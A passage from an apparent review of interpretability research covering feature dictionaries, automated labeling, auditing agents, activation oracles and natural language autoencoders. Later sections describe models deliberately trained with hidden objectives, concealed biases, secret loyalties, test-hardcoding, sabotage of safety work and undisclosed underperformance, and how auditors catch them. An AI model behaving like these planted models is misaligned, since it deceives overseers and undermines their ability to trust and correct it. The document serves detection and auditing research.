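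A more general version of the objection concerns the researchers' choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what prompts and documents Goodfire used, and listed kinds of text on which the results might not hold: patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, strings that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get around safety training. The post reports no experiment, but Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 research which found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

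In an example from Goodfire, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. In a sample with few weather reports, it would probably seem to respond only to Colorado. Missing the tornado response hardly matters for everyday questions, but safety researchers are often interested in the unusual inputs that a general sample leaves out. Dictionaries have the same weakness, but with neurons an analyst can at least test the same unit on new text without training anything again.

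### Training a model to be readable

The Transluce team suggests that ordinary changes in model design, such as mixtures of experts, may already be making neurons sparser. OpenAI has tried to do this deliberately. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), its researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few enough connections for an analyst to follow.

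For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text.

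OpenAI's researchers estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They found that larger sparse models offered a better balance between ability and interpretability, but they had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If the same ratio held for a model that ordinarily takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the sparse version would take 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>29</sup>. The lower figure is about what it would take to train a billion-latent dictionary for each layer of the 80-layer model in the earlier example. A developer would train those dictionaries once, whereas a sparse model would also need more compute every time it answered a question.

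## Can stronger models label features in place of people?

Whether researchers train a dictionary or use a model's own neurons, they end up with hundreds of thousands or millions of unlabeled components. Since 2023, they have increasingly used AI models to label them. An explainer model reads passages that activate a latent or neuron and describes what the passages have in common. A scorer model then tests the description on other passages.

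### Writing and scoring a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a version of this pipeline that many later studies use. They ran the target model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent activated. For each latent, Llama 3.1 70B received 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote a short description.

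Researchers commonly score a description in one of three ways:

- **Simulation:** The scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token. The score is the correlation with the real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.
- **Detection:** The scorer decides whether a passage activates the latent at all. Guessing scores 0.5.
- **Fuzzing:** The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Guessing again scores 0.5.

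Two latents from the paper show how much a label depends on which passages the explainer sees. For each, Llama wrote one label from only the strongest activations and another from a sample of the whole range.

| Passages shown | Label, shortened | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | A buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
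| Strongest | Food or events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On a test with 100 activating and 100 other passages, a detection score of 0.74 means 52 mistakes and a score of 0.93 means 14. On average, sampling passages from the whole range of activation strengths worked better than using only the strongest. The strongest passages for the "buffer" latent did not show that it also responds to the television character Buffy. For the food latent, however, including weaker passages obscured the pattern, and the label became almost useless.

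### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of latents

The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2 XL and scored the descriptions by simulation. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were not very interesting. The average score was only 0.15, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote.

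Later work improved the scores and lowered the cost. In July 2024, EleutherAI, which built the pipeline described above, estimated that labeling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Much of the saving came from replacing simulation with detection and fuzzing, which use far fewer tokens.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2024) still used simulation but trained a small model to do it. They also had the explainer write many candidate descriptions and kept the highest-scoring one. This helps because scores can vary widely between candidates. Among five candidates for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored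 0.86.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on the best descriptions of 2,000 neurons and used it to label all 458,752 neurons in the model. A Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, trained on some of those labels, did slightly better still.

On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's descriptions scored 0.55. The comparison somewhat favored the automated method, because it generated 25 candidates per neuron while the expert wrote about three, and because the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. With an ordinary Llama 70B as the simulator, the automated descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34.

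### What does a label cost?

The expert in that comparison took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, labeling a dictionary of 16 million latents would take one person about 480 working years, and labeling a billion latents would take 30,000.

The price of automated labels depends mostly on how carefully researchers check them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million latents. Scoring each label by detection on 100 passages adds $5,880 per million, even with Llama 70B as the scorer. Scoring with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about nine times as much. Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 on their whole project, or 2.3 cents per neuron for positive activations and the same for negative ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, including $45 on scoring.

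| Procedure | Cost per label | 16 million latents | 1 billion latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, no score | $0.0002 | $3,200 | $200,000 |
| One label, detection on 100 passages | $0.006 | $97,000 | $6.1 million |
| Best of 25 labels, small trained simulator | $0.023 | $370,000 | $23 million |
| The 540-latent project | $0.093 | $1.5 million | $93 million |

These are 2024 and 2025 prices. Even the most expensive procedure, in the last row, costs only 9.3 cents. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, 3.6 minutes of an expert's time costs $3, about 30 times as much.

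Labeling also becomes cheaper relative to training as dictionaries grow, because its cost rises in proportion to the number of latents while training compute rises faster. In the earlier example, training a dictionary of 16 million latents took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. That would cost roughly $90,000 at $2.50 per hour for an H100 chip and the chip speed that Anthropic's researchers assumed for their transcoders, about the same as labeling the latents and checking the labels by detection. A dictionary of a billion latents would cost about $80 million to train but only $6 million to label.

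A developer may have to label features more than once, because a dictionary retrained with a new random seed can have many latents with no close match in the old one. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a model that could reduce this repeated work. It writes a label directly from a latent's direction, without example passages, and works on dictionaries it did not see in training. With a small adapter, it can label latents from a different language model. But its training requires a filtered set of existing labels, which take a lot of compute to produce, and the researchers tested it mainly on Google's Gemma models.

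### Do stronger explainers write better labels?

Stronger models generally write better labels, but the gains shrink. OpenAI, and later EleutherAI in 2024, found that scores rose with the ability of the model writing the labels. In a later, larger study, Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than those from Llama 70B, and that both scored about as well as a human's. They had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's score.

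*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test to compare newer models. A language model writes text that fits the label, and the researchers check whether the text activates the latent. The table gives the success rate, averaged over two layers of each target model.

| Explainer | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.9 |
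| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7 | 52.7 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 50.6 | 26.9 |
| Small trained explainer | 50.3 | 55.4 | 40.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 labeled features far better than GPT-4o-mini on the two smaller target models, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o-mini on the largest. The size of that model may not be the reason, since its dictionary was also four to eight times larger than the others'.

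The trained explainers started as chat versions of the target models. During training, He and colleagues rewarded labels that led to text that activated the feature. The test measures almost the same thing, so part of the explainers' advantage comes from having trained on it. On a different test, of how well a label identifies activating passages, the trained explainer and GPT-5 scored about the same on Gemma 2 9B.

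A model may also have an advantage in explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained several models to label latents of Llama 3.1 8B from their directions. Llama 8B's labels for its own latents had a simulation score of 0.45, slightly above the 0.43 of the public labels it had learned from. Llama 70B's labels scored 0.40. After the researchers taught Llama 70B to convert the smaller model's activations into its own, it caught up on latents, but it still did worse at describing whole activations, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.50 for Llama 8B.

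If a model can label its own latents after some training, labeling does not require a more capable model. This matters for developers' most capable models, for which no stronger explainer exists. The training also needed few examples. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama 8B reached 71% of its final performance with about 1,000 labels per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set.

There is less evidence about explainers weaker than their targets. The closest test is a different task in the same paper, where a model had to predict how a target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers correctly 63% of the time. Llama 8B, a weaker explainer on this task, was correct 15% of the time for Qwen and 18% for itself. A weak explainer may therefore fail even with good training data, although predicting answers is not the same as labeling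 latents.

The size of the model being explained may also matter, but the results conflict. OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. In a later experiment with SAEs on Pythia models, explanation scores rose with model size.

### Why do the scores level off?

Part of the limit comes from the explainer. In the Transluce experiments, the best score rose with the number of candidate explanations, but with diminishing gains, and approached a fixed limit. Training the explainer raised that limit. Without training, GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 candidates to match the score it reached with 50 after training.

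Some neurons are also harder to describe than others, for both people and models. The automated descriptions tended to score poorly on the same neurons as the human expert's did.

Scoring is a third source of error, and possibly a large one. Li and colleagues examined 100 labels that an AI judge had given a score of zero for not matching the public label. They blamed the explainer for only 27% of these cases. Most of the others involved a faulty public label, inconsistent judging or a latent active too rarely to describe well.

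van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a latent keeps its score when the details of the procedure change. They used SAEs for Pythia 160M and the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between latents, where 0.75 or more counts as good. When they drew new activating passages from the same collection of text, reliability was about zero for simulation and no higher than 0.18 for detection. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict.

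Rewording the labels hardly changed the simulation and detection scores, so the scores reflected the labels' meaning. Average scores also stayed fairly stable, so a researcher can use them to describe a whole dictionary, but a single label's score is a poor reason to trust or reject that label.

Some tests are also easy to pass without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) analyzed fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 latents. In 91% of the activating passages, the strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule, answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, scored 0.98, while the AI scorers that had read the labels scored 0.84. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. With a more cautious assumption about their positions, the rule still scored 0.88.

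The AI scorers may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a small scorer that Chen trained on the stored passages lost 63% of its score on naturally cut text, so the risk is greater for scorers trained on those passages. The labels do carry information, because one commercial model reached a simulation score of 0.33 on naturally cut passages with the right labels and 0.01 when Chen shuffled them among latents.

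### What a high-scoring label can miss

The most common problem is a label that is too broad. Leo Gao noticed it during the GPT-4 project by Bills and colleagues, and a later example shows why ordinary scoring fails to detect it. Suppose a latent activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and a test uses 60 passages with "don't stop", 40 with "won't stop" and 100 random passages that do not activate the latent. The label "stop" fits all 100 activating passages, and the random passages can show that it is too broad only if some of them contain "stop".

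| Label | Score with random passages | Score with other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 100% | 50% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% |

The broad label is right about all the activating passages, and about all the random passages if none of them contains "stop". The narrow label misses the 40 passages with "won't". If researchers replace the random passages with ones such as "the bus stop", the broad label is wrong about all the replacements and scores no better than guessing.

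Vague labels pass tests against random passages more easily when the dictionary is larger. As latents split into more specific ones, a random passage becomes less likely to resemble the text that activates a given latent. Paulo and colleagues found higher scores for larger SAEs, but part of that improvement may come from easier tests. They suggest using passages that activate similar latents as harder counterexamples.

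A broad label can be very inaccurate, as a Gemma latent from the work of He and colleagues shows. Neuronpedia labeled it "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a sentence about HTML written from that label did not activate the latent. The trained explainer's label named the programming language Dart, and a sentence written from that label activated the latent more strongly than any passage on record.

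Labels based on activating text can also miss what a latent does. EleutherAI describes one latent in a Pythia model that activates on common function words and punctuation, with no visible pattern, and makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely. Llama described this latent correctly only after it received a list of the tokens that the latent promotes. Similarly, the earlier work on Llama found a neuron that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts.

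Paulo and colleagues also tested labels by changing a latent and checking whether the label described the resulting text. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones, so some that seem impossible to explain may only need a description of their effects. A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is right, either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and captured little or nothing of what the neurons cause.

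Finally, the explainer needs examples of text that activates each latent. These are hardest to find for the rarest latents, which are the main reason to train a larger dictionary. In a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 latents, 15% never activated in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues collected, and 30% activated fewer than 200 times. With 16,000 latents, only about 10% activated fewer than 200 times. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, finding 40 examples would take about 40 billion tokens. A large dictionary needs that much training text anyway, so researchers could save examples while they train the SAE, but they would have to plan to do so.

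### Good scores for untrained models

A label can be accurate and still describe nothing that the target model has learned, as with the randomly weighted GPT-2 mentioned earlier. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models cannot produce sensible text, but in many settings, especially for the larger models, labels for their latents had fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that kept the trained model's weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

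A random network can still pass information about its input from layer to layer. If "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector, an SAE can learn a latent for it at any layer, and "the word Tuesday" is a correct label for that latent. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random models mostly activated on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. The average score did not reflect this difference.

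A high score means that the label predicts when a latent activates, but a latent labeled "deception" may only detect the word "lie". An analyst looking for deception would still have to test whether the latent responds to deception that isn't indicated by any single word, and whether the model uses the latent.

The scores distinguish an untrained dictionary from a trained one. Paulo and colleagues labeled latents from an SAE with random weights, attached to a trained model. The typical detection score was 0.54, compared with 0.74 for a trained SAE. The scores are less effective at identifying partly trained dictionaries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In the version that came closest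 to ordinary SAEs, each latent's direction could move until its cosine similarity to the starting direction fell to 0.8, which leaves considerable room for learning.

Comparing latents with concepts that people have already marked may be a better test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tried this with SAEs for image models, using two annotated image datasets. Three of its measures dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. But this test requires people to annotate the data and covers only the concepts they thought to include.

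## Can AI agents take over the investigation itself?

Investigating a model's behavior takes more judgment than writing a label, which describes when one latent or neuron activates. The investigator has to choose which behavior to examine and where in the model to look, think of rival explanations, devise a test that would distinguish them, and decide when the evidence is good enough to stop. In the Dallas example, the researchers had to suspect the intermediate step through Texas and choose a test that would have failed if they were wrong.

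Researchers now give parts of this work to AI agents, language models that call tools, read the results and choose their next step. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) argues that the field needs agents because each problem requires choosing among many ways to interpret or edit a model, all with different side effects.

Agents have had mixed results on the small task of describing a single latent. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that could test hypotheses, change the model's activations and revise its description. The agent only matched the scores of EleutherAI's one-shot labeling, and human experts scored lower than both. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes an agent that proposes competing explanations and writes prompts to test them, and reports that it improved on one-shot labels for Gemma 2 models.

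### A hidden objective and four human teams

An auditing game tests a whole investigation. Researchers train a model to have a hidden fault, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which are the models that score answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

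The auditors therefore had to discover the model's motive, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Noticing chocolate in an odd recipe was not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded.

Four results are too few to show which tools made the difference, and no team can play twice because its members would already know the answer. Agents can start afresh as often as researchers like, so researchers can use them to compare tools. In later experiments at Anthropic, agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may have worked here mainly as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text. A developer with that data could search it directly.

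### How often do agents win?

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reported the first agent results on this game. An investigator agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

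Pooling seems to lose some of what the single runs find. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, four runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success, and many runs would have a much higher chance. So either the agents tend to fail for the same reasons or correct findings get lost when the runs are combined. The researchers also used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

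Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. Two other agents had narrower tasks. One wrote tests for behaviors that a researcher specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other probed models in hundreds of parallel conversations and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

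### Which tools help an agent?

AuditBench extends the comparison to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens per run and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Claude investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations, far more than human auditors could do.

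| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The target continues an answer that begins with supplied words | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavior audit | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's text, and they worked because another model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. Agents that could have the target continue plain text didn't try this in two-thirds of their runs.

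Tools that use the target's activations helped only on the easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker secrecy training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by more than 3 percentage points. SAEs made little difference overall, though they helped in individual cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, and 14 or 15 with each of three other tools.

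Agents also failed to use good evidence. One target cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Shifting activations toward honesty often made the target confess to faults it didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available.

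### Putting a question to an activation

Some newer tools do without a dictionary. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An analyst records activations from the target and writes a question such as "What is the secret word?" preceded by placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one recorded activation at each placeholder:

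h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and v is the recorded activation, rescaled to the length of h. The rest of the oracle then processes the result as it would any other input.

The oracle learns from about a million examples whose answers are known in advance. Some are questions about instructions that the target received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle has to predict the tokens just before or after the recorded ones. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. At $2.50 an hour, the smaller run costs $25.

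Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles with other methods on four auditing tasks, and the oracles matched or beat every other method on three of them. But the oracles were still wrong most of the time on some hard tasks. On models trained to hide a secret word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On facts about fictional people that the target model had learned in training, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35%.

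Oracles also answer when they have little evidence. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On a secret-word task, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. Out of 100 cases, an analyst would get about 18 right answers and one wrong one, instead of 47 right and 53 wrong.

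A correct answer may also reveal nothing about the target's reasoning, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and give an answer that anyone could get by reading that text. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on questions that are hard to answer from the text alone. This made the answers more specific, but the oracles still often invented things.

### Describing an activation without a question

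An analyst who asks an oracle about deception must already suspect deception. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, describe an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built them from two copies of the target model. The verbalizer, V, turns an activation h into a short text. The reconstructor, R, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

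‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This is the same squared error that an SAE minimizes, with a few paragraphs of English in place of a list of active latents. The formula doesn't require the English to make sense, and in early experiments it sometimes turned into gibberish. Both copies were therefore first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions. The unexplained variance fell from 60–70% after the first stage to 20–40% after reinforcement learning.

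For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, which costs about $1,400 at the same price. Using an NLA can cost more than training it. Each activation produces about 500 tokens of description, so a 10,000-token transcript produces 5 million, which would take a person about 250 hours to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of longer transcripts, which many real audits involve.

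In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging activations over a window of tokens. With 256-token windows, the same transcript would need only about 40 descriptions. Averaging blurred anything present at only a single token, so the NLA found secret words less often as the windows grew. Larger windows made it better at detecting that the target had made something up, until the window was longer than the invented passage.

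Anthropic has used NLAs on its frontier models, including in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English question in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question was in English but the answer was still in another language.

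In the game with the 47 biases, agents with an NLA could also find the hidden motive without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. An SAE trained on similar general text did not reliably help. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the reward models behind them. Agents with access to all the training data mostly searched the data from later stages of training, so they did worse than agents with only the pretraining text, which contained the invented study.

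### Can a good reconstruction come from a wrong description?

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the target model has processed, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The descriptions are more often right about the theme than about the details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so analysts give them more weight.

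Bazzani and Mossing used an AI judge to reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check only claims about the text, but auditors mostly want to know about the target's reasoning.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training objective itself, because a description can be specific enough to pick out the right activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

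The longer training runs by Bazzani and Mossing support the objection. Reconstruction kept improving, but after the first 100 of 500 steps the descriptions became worse at revealing how the target solved math problems and when a book was written. Editing experiments suggest that descriptions can still capture something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to Opus 4.6. The model then changed the rhyme it was about to write. This worked only about half the time.

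Tests on planted behaviors may also exaggerate how useful these tools are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether the tools help predict how a model's ordinary behavior changes when someone edits the prompt. None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behavior, but NLA descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit affected the behavior.

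### How long does it take to check an agent?

The best evidence on checking time comes from a blind test at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts and wrote a report on each model. A researcher who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

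The reports alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarizing thousands of them, many of which showed other misbehavior. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading all 2,100 at a minute each would have taken 35 hours, so the auditor saved most of the labor even though its conclusions were unreliable.

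This was a fairly easy case because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The two harmless models also showed some warning signs, which someone would have had to follow up in a real audit.

AuditBench cannot measure how often agents report a hidden behavior in a model that has none, since all 56 targets have a planted behavior. A run also counts as a success if only one of its ten guesses is right. In the benchmark, a program finds that guess by comparing all ten with the known answer, but the answer isn't known for a real model, so a person would have to check each guess.

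Checking false findings could easily take up most of an auditor's time. Suppose auditors look for 200 possible faults in a new model, which has two of them. An agent finds each real fault half the time and wrongly reports 5% of the absent ones. On average, it reports one real fault and about ten false ones. If each report takes three hours to check, about as long as it takes to interpret one attribution graph, checking them all takes about 33 hours. Halving the rate of false reports would save about 15 hours.

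When the correct answer is unknown, researchers can still check whether a measurement changes when it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested without saying so, and varied things that ought to affect this. The estimates were usually higher on tests than in real use, and tended to fall when the researchers made the tests more realistic. People still had to check that the AI model grading the NLAs' descriptions was reliable, so two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97%. This kind of labor grows slowly, because the grader can then process thousands of descriptions.

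### What if the analyst shares the target's faults?

Anthropic already uses Claude models to help build, monitor and assess later ones. Treutlein and colleagues describe the worst case as a model that deliberately undermines safety research, for instance by designing flawed experiments. Less dramatically, a model might do weaker work on safety research than on other tasks without disclosing it, and its developers could mistake the results for the best it can do.

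The problem is more direct for NLAs and most activation oracles because they start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even when its target would not, because its reward depends on how much of the activation it conveys. This is plausible but unproven. A verbalizer might also be unable to put some things into words, such as a hidden trigger that the target cannot describe.

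Auditors could use a different model as the analyst. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that a decoder from one model family can explain activations from another after some adaptation. With a small adapter alone, performance dropped only moderately. The earlier experiments with Llama suggested that models may have some advantage in explaining themselves, so using a different model could reduce accuracy somewhat. Models from different companies may also share blind spots if they were trained on much the same text.

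Researchers can use interventions to check a claim without trusting the analyst who made it. If an agent claims that an activation represents Italy, a researcher can replace it with one recorded from a prompt about another country and see whether the model's answer changes to match. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a tool that lets agents run such tests themselves, with advice to try several prompt pairs and wordings. For the check to be independent, someone other than the agent would have to repeat a sample of the tests.

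Repeating an agent's tests can expose false findings, but it doesn't show what the agent missed. An agent that does less work without saying so reports fewer findings, and all of them may be correct. To estimate how much an agent misses, developers can include models with planted faults among those it audits, without telling it which they are. They need new planted models from time to time, and this method probably underestimates how much the agent misses. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a fault may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training.

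## Does safety work need a complete account of the model?

How much work interpretation takes depends on its purpose. If a model deletes a customer's files, investigators have the transcript and can replay it, so they only need to understand the parts of the model that influenced that action. A developer who wants to guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone has to rule out deception on every input, including inputs nobody has tried.

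### What a guarantee would require

Elhage and colleagues discussed the second goal in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make claims about the whole list, such as that no feature takes part in deliberate deception. This idea, called enumerative safety, rests on the following argument:

1. Any dangerous behavior depends on features inside the model.
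2. Researchers have a complete list of those features and know how they combine.
3. Nothing on the list, alone or in combination, would produce the dangerous behavior.
4. Therefore, the model will not behave that way.

Finding every feature might take more compute than training the model did. A nearly complete list of features isn't enough, because the dangerous mechanism could be among the rare features that dictionaries tend to miss. The labels would also have to be extremely reliable. If one label in 10,000 were wrong, a dictionary with a billion latents would have 100,000 wrong labels, and any of those could be on the feature that matters.

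Knowing how features combine is a separate problem. Features in superposition overlap slightly, so a model's weights can seem to connect unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to reasoning about a whole model. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. Two layers with a million latents each have a trillion possible connections to check. If 100 latents are active in each layer on one token, only 10,000 connections matter for that token.

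The argument for targeted tools needs much less:

1. Researchers know which behavior concerns them.
2. They can collect cases where it occurs and similar cases where it does not.
3. Some measurement of the model separates the two groups and also works on new cases.
4. Therefore, researchers can detect the behavior without understanding the rest of the model.

Explaining a single incident works in much the same way, except that investigators look for a change that would have prevented the action. In both cases, the amount of work depends mainly on how many behaviors or incidents researchers study, much less on how many features the model has. But the argument covers only behaviors that someone has thought of, and it fails if the measurement stops working on unfamiliar cases.

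### Simple probes against dictionaries

A linear probe, the simple classifier that Chanin and colleagues used to check latents in Gemma, is one of the cheapest targeted tools. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub> + b

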